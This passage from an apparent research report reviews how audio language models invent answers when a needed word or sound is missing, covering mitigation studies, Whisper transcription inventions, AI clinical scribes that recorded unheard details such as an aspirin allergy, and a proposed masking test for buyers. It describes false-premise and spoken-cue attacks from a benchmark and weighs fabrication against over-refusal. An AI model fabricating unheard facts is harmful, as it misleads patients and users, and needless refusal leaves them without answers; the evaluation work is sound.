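| Step-by-step reasoning | 514 | 334 | 152 | 92 (61%) |
| Transcribe or describe first | 527 | 320 | 153 | 99 (65%) |
| Fine-tuning | 537 | 319 | 144 | 98 (68%) |

The last column is calculated from the published shares of answers that stopped being right or stopped being wrong. Ma and colleagues define these as shares of the formerly right and formerly wrong answers, but the numbers add up only as shares of all questions. A model that refused at random would replace a wrong answer 44% of the time, so every method is selective, but only somewhat. Roughly a third of the refusals still replaced a correct answer.

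Fine-tuning helped most on speech. With the instruction, only 54% of the refusals on speech questions replaced a wrong answer, barely better than the 49% expected at random. With fine-tuning, 68% did. The models tested on speech had been fine-tuned only on music or environmental sounds, so the tendency to decline seems to carry over between kinds of audio. But stronger fine-tuning made refusals more frequent, and eventually they replaced more right answers than wrong ones.

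This kind of training changes the incentive to answer by including examples in which declining is the correct output, but it doesn't directly teach the model to notice when information is missing. The "I don't know" label depends on whether the model makes mistakes, so a hard question about a clear recording gets the label, while a question about an incomplete recording may not if the answer is easy to guess. MMAU also tests ordinary audio understanding, so the results don't show how the model would respond if a cue were masked.

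The recipe could easily include masked recordings. A model that guesses "Boston" 20% of the time would be right five times in a row only about once in 3,000 attempts, so the masked Boston recording would almost always get the "I don't know" label. A question with one obvious answer, such as Gutenberg for a printer, might not get the label, because the model could guess correctly all five times. It would be safer to assign the label directly to every recording whose decisive cue the researchers had removed.

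### Training on sounds that are absent

Most audio training data describe what a recording contains and rarely mention what it doesn't. A model can therefore learn to confirm sounds without learning to rule them out. *Teaching Audio-Aware Large Language Models What Does Not Hear* (Kuan and Lee, 2025) addresses this by adding descriptions of absent sounds to the training data.

The researchers started from written captions of recordings, such as "A woman talks nearby as water pours". For each caption, they asked the text model Llama-3.1-8B either to replay the audio in words or to list sounds that are absent. For this example, the model listed a car driving by, birds chirping and a dog barking as absent. The researchers then replaced the captions with the actual recordings and trained an adapter to make the same text model produce the same descriptions, leaving the text model and the speech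 encoder unchanged.

They tested the result with yes-or-no questions about whether a sound occurs in a recording. As a control, they trained a second adapter on the same number of examples, all describing sounds that were present. The table shows the results in percent. The first two columns are calculated from overall accuracy and the share of "yes" answers, assuming that half the questions are about sounds that are present, an assumption that fits the other published scores.

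| Training examples | "Yes" when the sound is present | "No" when the sound is absent | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on Clotho-AQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present sounds only | 91 | 42 | 66.3 | 81.5 |
| Present and absent sounds | 91 | 64 | 77.5 | 84.3 |

The model rejected far more absent sounds and still recognised as many of the present ones. Its accuracy on Clotho-AQA, a general set of questions about sounds, also rose slightly. This is the best tradeoff among the remedies here, since the improvement had no visible drawback. But the model still reported 36% of the absent sounds as present.

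The source of the descriptions mattered a great deal. When Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the descriptions of present and absent sounds, overall accuracy was 52.6%, barely above chance. A frozen text model may be easier to steer with descriptions in its own style, so a developer probably can't reuse one set of examples for every model.

Kuan and Lee didn't test masked words, and they point out that invented speech has been little studied. Their method seems to help the model notice when a sound is missing, because it teaches the model to check for the sound before confirming it. For speech, the equivalent would be a description such as "the second speaker names a city, but noise covers the name". A list of words that were never spoken would be less useful, because it would teach the model that no city was named, not that the name couldn't be heard.

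### Questions that take an absent sound for granted

Real questions often don't ask whether something is there. *Audio Hallucination Attacks* (Seth, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a recording of ocean waves without seagulls. When asked directly, Gemini 3 Pro correctly said that no seagulls were audible, but it described them when asked how far away they seemed to be.

The researchers built a test of 6,500 questions, AHA-Eval, around this difference. An explicit question asks whether a sound is present, while an implicit one presupposes it. Some of the absent sounds are plausible in the scene, such as a cow in an outdoor recording, and others are random. Gemini 3 Pro accepted plausible absent sounds 22.0% of the time with explicit questions and 71.1% of the time with implicit ones. In another set, the researchers began the recording with a synthesized voice saying something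 like "Wait, I definitely heard a dog barking in the distance."

They then built AHA-Guard, a training set of 120,000 pairs of replies, each with one preferred and one rejected reply. They used it to fine-tune Qwen2.5-Omni with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. The table shows how often, in percent, the model accepted the absent sound. GPT-5.2 judged the replies, and its judgments matched people's on 92.4% of a sample of 200.

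| False cue | Question | Absent sound | No change | Step-by-step prompt | Trained on AHA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the question only | Explicit | Random | 23.6 | 13.6 | 13.9 |
| | Explicit | Plausible | 28.3 | 21.6 | 33.2 |
| | Implicit | Random | 68.7 | 82.9 | 39.0 |
| | Implicit | Plausible | 79.2 | 86.9 | 40.2 |
| Spoken in the recording | Explicit | Random | 68.9 | 79.4 | 68.9 |
| | Explicit | Plausible | 94.6 | 94.2 | 67.8 |
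| | Implicit | Random | 59.6 | 72.2 | 40.6 |
| | Implicit | Plausible | 96.7 | 97.3 | 86.6 |

(When the false cue is spoken, the explicit question asks for a description of everything audible.)

Training reduced the error rate by "up to 49%", according to Seth and colleagues. That largest reduction was for implicit questions about plausible sounds when the false cue was only in the question. The model got slightly worse at explicit questions about plausible sounds. Asking it to reason step by step helped with explicit questions in text but made it more likely to accept a false premise, probably because the reasoning starts from the premise and elaborates on it.

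The effect on over-refusal is unknown. Seth and colleagues included questions about real sounds in the training data to stop the model from denying everything, and conclude that it developed no such bias. But they don't report how often the trained model denies a sound that is present, which they would need to support this conclusion.

AHA-Guard trains the model to check a question's premise, which targets the failure to notice a missing cue and probably also the incentive to go along with the question. In the masked Boston recording, however, the premise is true, because the second speaker does name a favorite city. A model trained only to reject false premises might answer that the speaker never mentions a city, which avoids inventing one but misleads the user about what to do next. The trained model also remained susceptible to spoken cues. When a voice in the recording had suggested a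 plausible sound, much as the first speaker's mention of Miami suggests a city, the model still accepted the suggestion in 86.6% of its replies to implicit questions.

### Subtracting the prior while the model answers

Contrastive decoding leaves the model's weights alone and changes how the software picks each token. Hsu, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Object Hallucination in Large Audio-Language Models via Audio-Aware Decoding*, run the model twice at every step, once with the recording and once with silence of the same length. Each run gives every possible token a score, and the software combines the two:

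adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with audio − α × score with silence.

α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 0 is ordinary decoding. Suppose the recording contains only a dog and the question is whether a cat is meowing. With the recording, "yes" scores 2.0 and "no" scores 1.5, so the model would answer yes. With silence instead, "yes" scores 2.5 and "no" scores 0.5, so the recording makes "yes" less likely and "no" more likely. At α = 1, the adjusted scores are 2 × 2.0 − 2.5 = 1.5 for "yes" and 2 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 2.5 for "no", so the answer changes to no.

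Hsu and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions about whether a sound is present. The table shows Qwen2-Audio's results, in percent, when the absent sounds were chosen at random. The second and third columns are again calculated from the accuracy and the share of "yes" answers.

| α | "Yes" when present | "No" when absent | Accuracy | Accuracy on Clotho-AQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 27 | 59.4 | 75.9 |
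| 0.5 | 92 | 50 | 70.5 | 81.4 |
| 1.0 | 86 | 67 | 76.2 | 81.3 |
| 1.5 | 76 | 77 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| 2.0 | 63 | 85 | 73.8 | 75.1 |

A mild correction, raising α from 0 to 0.5, almost doubles the share of absent sounds that the model rejects, without making it miss more of the present ones. A stronger correction, raising α from 1.5 to 2.0, gains 8 points on absent sounds but loses 13 on present ones. The method also roughly doubles the computation, since the model must run twice for every token.

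The method worked much less well when the absent sounds often occur alongside those in the recording. The researchers focus on the F1 score for "no" answers, which combines how many absent sounds the model rejects with how often its "no" is right. For Qwen2-Audio, this score rose from 0.281 to 0.435 at α = 1, but accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.0%, below the 50% that guessing would give. The model answered "no" more often without getting better at telling absent sounds from present ones.

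Judging by the formula, the method could backfire on masked words, which Hsu and colleagues didn't test. The scores below are invented examples for three ways of starting a reply about the masked Boston recording.

| Start of the reply | Score with the masked recording | Score with silence | Adjusted score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| "Miami" | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| "I couldn't hear" | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

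"Miami" gains the most because the first speaker says it, so its score is much higher with the recording than with silence. The formula rewards any answer that depends on the audio, including a word from the wrong speaker. The admission's score falls because the model is more likely to say it heard nothing when the recording is silent, and the formula subtracts the score from the silent recording. This second effect is plausible for models such as Qwen2.5-Omni, which often declined to answer when whole recordings were silent. A simple experiment on masked recordings would show whether either effect occurs in practice.

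Later work varies what the software subtracts and when. *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) describes a version that contrasts the recording with a degraded copy instead of silence, one that applies the correction only when the model is uncertain about the next token, and one that contrasts the model's later layers with its earlier ones. *TAD* (2026) keeps the silent reference but uses the model's confidence to adjust the correction for each token. Soi and colleagues have built four such methods into their hallucination benchmark and point out that contrasting layers leaves the audio unchanged, so it doesn't directly separate what the model heard from what it expected. All of these methods act mainly on what the model expects. They can lower the score of a guess but can't restore a missing word, so the user benefits only if the model instead admits it doesn't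 know.

### Training a model to use the audio more

Training on questions that the model can't answer without listening can also weaken the prior's influence. He and colleagues did this using their sorting of AudioMCQ, described earlier. They first trained Qwen2.5-Omni on example answers, either to the questions that models could often guess from silence or to a mixture of all questions. They then used reinforcement learning on the questions that models usually couldn't guess, having the model try each question several times and reinforcing the attempts that scored better than the others.

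Both versions did well on ordinary benchmarks. Starting with the guessable questions gave the best result on a 1,000-question version of MMAU (78.2%), and starting with the mixture gave the best results on MMAR (67.0%) and MMSU (71.7%). By the researchers' criterion, 53.9% of the questions in that version of MMAU can be guessed from silent audio, compared with about a third in MMAR and MMSU. A high score on MMAU is therefore weaker evidence that a model uses the audio than a high score on the other two.

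These scores are little evidence of how the model handles missing cues or whether it over-refuses. Every question in AudioMCQ has a correct option among the four, so the model learns to rely more on the audio but also to always answer. That should help when traffic partly covers "Boston", but when noise has replaced the word, the model may just search the audio more closely for an answer that isn't there. Adding masked copies of the same questions, with "can't tell" as the correct option, would test whether the model can use the sound to decide when to decline.

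Other researchers have tried to direct the model's attention to the right part of the input. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering*, use spoken questions about written passages, the reverse of the usual setup in this report. They fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio to pick out the passages that contain the evidence, then measured its attention to each passage. The system marks the passages where attention exceeds a threshold and gives the marked text to a second model, which writes the answer.

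Fine-tuning raised a combined score for finding the right passages and leaving out the wrong ones from 43.5% to 80.0% on SQuAD. The final answers improved much less, by between 0.1 and 4.4 percentage points across four models and three datasets. Yang and colleagues say that the method reduces hallucination, but they measured how many answers exactly matched the reference, on questions that have answers. A system could abstain when no passage exceeds the threshold, which would make the method relevant to missing evidence, but they didn't test this. If applied to audio, the method might also fail on the Boston recording, because only one word of the relevant sentence is missing.

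Yan and colleagues' redesigned speech recogniser, which has audio-only attention layers, takes the same idea further. On intact speech, it made up far fewer words, while the share of words it transcribed correctly fell only slightly, from 94.58% to 94.16%.

### Comparing the answer with one given without the input

If a model would have given the same answer without hearing anything, the answer may not depend on the recording. Asadi and colleagues propose a similar check for images, which compares the range of answers a system gives to a type of question with and without the images. If the two ranges look alike, that is a warning sign that the system isn't basing its answers on the images. This check can test a system before use without changing the model.

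A developer could also apply the idea to each reply and withhold any answer that stays the same when the input is removed. This would catch "Paris" on the masked Boston recording if the model also says "Paris" without the audio. It would not catch Audio Flamingo 3's "Miami", because nothing would have suggested that city without the recording.

The rule would also reject many correct answers. On MMAU, the eight models in Foo and colleagues' study averaged 68.6% with audio and 44.6% without. Between 13.2% (68.6 + 44.6 − 100) and 44.6% of the questions must therefore have been answered correctly both ways. The rule would withhold all of these answers, or 19% to 65% of the correct answers given with audio. It should reject fewer correct answers to open questions, since a blind guess is less likely to be right without a list of options. Still, a person who asks what animal is mooing should get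 an answer, even though the model could have guessed it without the audio.

A milder option would be to treat a match as a reason for a second check, such as a probe of the model's internal state. The comparison requires running the model twice, but both runs can happen at the same time, so it need not add much delay.

### Rewarding a request to repeat

Most of these remedies aim for a correct "no" or "I don't know", and none trains the model to say which part of the recording it missed. Ma and colleagues suggest asking for additional information as a direction for future work. The closest training described so far is OpenAI's for GPT-5, which rewards the model for admitting that it can't complete a task without the missing image, though this is different from asking the user to repeat the input.

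The test-time changes that Huang and colleagues tried help little with masked words. Transcribing first made only a small, uneven difference, and developers can't widen the mask in deployment because they don't know in advance where the gap is. Huang and colleagues say they don't intend EAR, their scoring of repairs, as a direct training objective, although it looks like a natural reward for training.

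A simplified version shows one difficulty. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer to an answerable recording, 1 point for a request to repeat when the decisive cue is masked, and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability that the cue is missing, judging by what the model has heard, and p the probability that its answer is right if the cue is there. Answering earns (1 − q)p on average and asking earns q, so asking is better only when

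q > p/(1 + p).

For p = 0.9, q must exceed 47%. A model that estimates a 40% chance that it missed the city would still score higher by naming one. If each invented answer to a masked recording also lost 3 points, the threshold would fall to 0.9/4.9, or about 18%. The reward therefore has to penalize inventions as well as credit repairs, and the size of the penalty determines how many needless requests the user gets.

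The choice of training recordings matters as much as how points are awarded. If half of them had a masked answer, the model could learn to expect masked answers far more often than they occur with real users. If noise always covered the answer, the model could learn to ask for a repetition whenever it heard noise, even when the noise covered only "you" and the city was clear. The control recordings in *Pardon?* would help prevent this because they put noise over an unimportant word, and the model would earn a point for them only by answering.

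## How far can such a model be relied on in use?

Accuracy on intact recordings predicts a model's error rate in use only if nearly every recording contains its decisive cue. Let m be the share of recordings that have lost the cue, C the accuracy when the cue is present, and h the rate at which the model fabricates an answer when it is missing. Then

error rate = (1 − m)(1 − C) + m × h.

On WDYL, Gemini 2.5 had a C of 99.5% and an h of at most 37%. If 5% of recordings have lost their cue, 1,000 questions, each on a different recording, would produce about 5 errors on the 950 intact recordings (950 × 0.005) and up to 19 on the 50 without the cue (50 × 0.37). At that upper limit, lost cues would cause about four fifths of all errors, and a test on only intact recordings would miss these errors. If h were 10%, lost cues would still cause about half of all errors.

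The table applies the formula to other results from the one-word masking experiment, again with 50 lost cues per 1,000 questions. It treats every reply scored 0 as a fabrication, which may overstate h.

| Model and dataset | Errors with the cue present | Errors with the cue lost | Share due to lost cues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5, WDYL | 5 | 0–19 | 0–80 |
| GPT-4o, WDYL | 81 | 25–37 | 23–32 |
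| Qwen2.5-Omni, WDYL | 216 | 49–50 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5, SLUE-SQA-5 | 326 | 39–44 | 11–12 |

If a model often fails on clear recordings, lost cues are a secondary problem. As its accuracy on clear recordings improves, lost cues become the main problem, unless h falls just as fast.

The weakest part of this estimate is m. Huang and colleagues name noise, transmission loss and overlapping speech as causes of lost cues but don't estimate how common they are. With h at its upper limit, lost cues cause most of Gemini 2.5's errors on WDYL once m exceeds 1.3%.

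### Correct words that the model barely needed to hear

Accuracy on intact speech doesn't show that a model relied on the sound of the words it got right. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four speech recognisers and two speech language models on audiobooks, meetings and talks. They compared the probability a model gave to a word in the original recording with the probability it gave to the same word after they replaced that word's audio with silence, keeping the preceding text the same.

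Suppose a model gives "Boston" a probability of 90% when the word is audible and 3% when it is silenced. The ratio is 30, so the model relied heavily on the sound. If it gives "of" 95% when audible and 80% when silenced, the ratio is about 1.2, because the context was nearly enough to predict the word. The researchers counted a word as weakly dependent on its own sound if the ratio was 2 or less.

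Depending on the model, 33 to 49% of the correctly transcribed words were weakly dependent. When the models transcribed the silenced recordings, they wrote 69 to 96% of the weakly dependent words and phrases, but only 3 to 17% of the others. Much of this is the same harmless restoration that people perform with "legislatures". But a developer who sees only the correct transcript can't tell which words the model would have written even if they had been silenced.

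The share of weakly dependent words had no visible relation to the word error rate. The rank correlation was 0.03 across 18 combinations of model and dataset, which is too few to rule out a moderate link. Granite Speech 4.1 made the fewest transcription errors of the six models but had the second-highest share of weakly dependent words.

### Invented sentences in transcripts

The best-known evidence from real recordings concerns Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke and colleagues (2024) ran it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder, and of a control group. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these were explicitly harmful. In one example, a speaker says that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper adds a passage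 in which he kills a number of people.

Invented text was more common for people whose recordings contained longer stretches without speech. This makes pauses a likely trigger, but it is only a correlation, and people with aphasia may also speak in other ways that are hard to transcribe automatically. Pauses also differ from missing cues, because nobody is speaking and the correct transcript is blank.

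Researchers have tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings with no speech, where any words it produces must be invented. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) quotes a rate of 40.3% from earlier work by Barański and colleagues. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, measured 86.88% on a different test set. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, found that it produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone and 97.0% of 600 clips of music. Both of Zolkepli's rates rise to 100% if a lone full stop counts as output, so a published rate means little without the test set and the counting rule.

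Some newer recognisers also produce text when given noise. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR did so for 25.2% of the noise files and FunASR for 29.3%. The researchers compiled the files themselves and used them to show the advantage of their own model, which produced text for 4.5%.

These experiments show that an absence of speech is enough to trigger invention, but not what a recogniser does when a single word drops out of a sentence. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, using 3,611 segments of real company earnings calls, all of which contain speech. Paid annotators listened to each segment and marked any text from seven recognisers that matched nothing in the audio. On average, 30.9% of the transcripts contained such text, often a short filler such as "thank you" or "okay".

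Barański and colleagues picked segments on which the recognisers disagreed, so this isn't the rate in ordinary use. The person who settled disputes between annotators marked 14% of the examples as inaudible, which makes lost words a plausible cause of some inventions. But the researchers don't report whether the inventions occurred at the inaudible points.

### Clinical notes

AI scribes listen to a medical consultation and draft the note for the clinician to sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial scribes the same 142 consultations, none of which involved a real patient. Two scribes received audio and the third received a transcript. AI models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and further models tried to refute each suspected error. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. Clinicians reviewed some of the surviving errors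 in two separate blind checks, and upheld 20 of 21 in one and 12 of 12 in the other.

Several errors closely resemble the case of the masked Boston recording. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, and the note records an aspirin allergy. This could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. In another consultation, the patient's name is inaudible, and the note calls the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. For ten consultations without a physical examination, scribes wrote up the patient's account as examination findings.

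This is the strongest evidence from commercial products that missing information leads to invention. It is not a controlled test, because no copy of the chest-pain consultation has the answer audible. "Gemzar" could also be a garbled version of a real name that the scribe partly heard. Fox and colleagues didn't count how often a scribe left an unknown blank or flagged it, so their audit documents individual cases but gives no fabrication rate.

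The overall error rate also depends on what information the scribes had and how their notes were reviewed. None of the scribes had a patient record, which in a clinic might supply the name and sex. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. The standard of review affects the rate far more. In a sample of 115 notes, 27.8% contained an error when the reviewing models had to refute every suspected error they defensibly could, and 96.5% did under a lenient instruction. Physicians' notes contain inventions too. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe vendor's study by Palm and colleagues (2025), which found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same encounters.

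The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reviewed how the province approved 20 AI scribe vendors. The procurement agency had sent all of them the same two simulated consultations, and medical professionals evaluated the notes. Nine vendors' notes contained invented material, and 12 vendors' notes named a different drug from the one prescribed. Some notes reported "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses.

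The invented material concerns things nobody said, so the cues for it were never in the recordings. The auditor didn't report whether any part of the recordings was hard to hear, and the wrong drugs could be simple mishearings. The figures are also counts of vendors with at least one such error, not the share of notes affected. The approvals took effect in April 2025, so the tested versions are well over a year old.

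### Voice agents on poor lines

There is much less evidence on voice agents. *AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 audio models on more than 4,420 samples, including emergency calls and exchanges with voice assistants, and hallucination was one of the six things it measured. But it is a benchmark of models and doesn't measure what an agent does in service when a phone line drops a word. The masking experiment included silent gaps, which resemble dropouts, and *MSI-Bench* used another voice to mask facts. Both were laboratory tests, so they give good reason to suspect that voice agents in use invent answers when a cue is missing, but they don't confirm it.

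An agent that takes a booking must collect several details, any of which may be inaudible. Suppose it needs ten, each has an independent 1% chance of being inaudible, and the agent invents 37% of the inaudible ones. It would then invent at least one detail in about 3.6% of calls (1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.37)^10).

A live call, unlike a recording, also lets the caller correct a guess, but only if the agent reads back each detail and waits for an answer.

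### Why these errors escape notice

An invented entry in a note, like the answer "Miami", is fluent, of the expected type and not marked as a guess. A pharmacist might question a patient's name if it were given as Gemzar, but an aspirin allergy is an ordinary entry in a medical record, so a reader who didn't hear the consultation has no reason to doubt it.

Software that checks only the text has the same difficulty. Barański and colleagues tried to detect transcripts with invented text by their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Perplexity did little better than chance, with an AUROC of at most 0.62. Their best detector for Whisper large-v3 used the model's internal activations. It found 58.5% of the transcripts with invented text, and nearly half of its alarms were false.

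The usual safeguard is a professional who checks the text. After the Ontario audit, the responsible minister told reporters that doctors make the final decisions (CP24, 2026). But the province's scribes didn't require doctors to confirm reviewing a note. The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario recommended adding this step, and the procurement agency agreed to look into whether it was feasible.

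A confirmation button would help only if the doctor compared the note with what the patient said. The doctor may still remember the conversation an hour later, but a colleague who reads the note next year will have only the text. Fox and colleagues didn't measure how many errors a signing clinician catches, so their audit can't show how well this safeguard works.

Occasional spot checks are also unreliable. In the Gemini example, up to 18.5 of every 1,000 replies would be invented. At that maximum rate, a manager who compared 50 random replies with their recordings would have a 39% chance of finding no invented replies (0.9815^50).

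### A test that a buyer or developer could run

Deliberately masking the decisive cue makes the failure frequent enough to measure. The test should use recordings of people in the setting where the system will be used, because the cascade described earlier looked far more reliable on synthesized speech than on human speech. The recordings should also keep their pauses and background noise. Zolkepli searched for clips that made a recogniser invent or endlessly repeat text, and found that 54.70% of the clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio, did so. The figure was 0.41% for GigaSpeech, which draws on similar material but keeps only the stretches with speech.

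The buyer then asks each question under four conditions.

| What the system receives | Right response | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| Intact recording | The answer | Correct answers, wrong answers, over-refusals |
| Recording with an unimportant word masked | The answer | The same, reported separately |
| Recording with the decisive cue masked | Say what was inaudible, or ask for it again | Fabricated answers, repairs, bare refusals |
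| No recording | Say that no recording arrived | Fabricated answers, and correct guesses compared with chance |

As in the one-word masking experiment, the pairing isolates the effect of the mask. Masking the unimportant word shows whether a system asks for a repetition whenever a recording contains noise. People who don't know the answers should listen to the masked recordings first, to confirm that the cue is gone.

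The masks should include noise, silence, music and a second voice, because a system that detects one type may miss another. Some should cover exactly one word and others a longer stretch, since models detect long gaps more readily. The test should use the same prompt and settings as in service, because both can change how often the system guesses.

Combined scores such as EAR and R don't distinguish between accuracy, fabrication and over-refusal, or between repairs and bare refusals, so each needs its own rate.

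Testing the model without the recordings shows how much of its accuracy depends on the audio, provided that the buyer corrects multiple-choice scores for chance. It also shows whether the model invents content when a file fails to load, as vision-language models often do when an image is missing.

Scoring needs a fixed written instruction and a human check on a sample of the verdicts. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction, with the same reviewing model and evidence, the share of candidate errors that the model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Two vendors' error rates are comparable only if both were scored with the same instruction.

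The buyer should also run the test without the vendor's help. Ontario's vendors generated their notes offline and submitted them, so they could have processed the recordings several times and picked the best result. Accuracy made up only 4% of the total score, and a vendor could score zero on it and still qualify.

The test needs more than a few dozen masked recordings. If a system invents nothing on 100 of them, its true fabrication rate could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 recordings with no fabrications. The buyer should repeat the test after updates, which may arrive unannounced. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three scribes.

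The buyer also needs m to turn these rates into an expected error rate. People can estimate m by listening to a random sample of real recordings, with the speakers' consent, and marking those in which a needed word is inaudible. The choice of system can depend on this estimate. Suppose system A has an accuracy of 99% and fabricates answers to 60% of masked recordings, while system B has an accuracy of 97% and fabricates answers to 10%. By the formula, A makes fewer errors only if m is below about 3.8%. At an m of 10%, A makes 69 errors per 1,000 questions and B makes 37. If most of B's errors on intact recordings are needless requests to repeat, B may be the better choice even at a lower m, because users can see and correct those errors.
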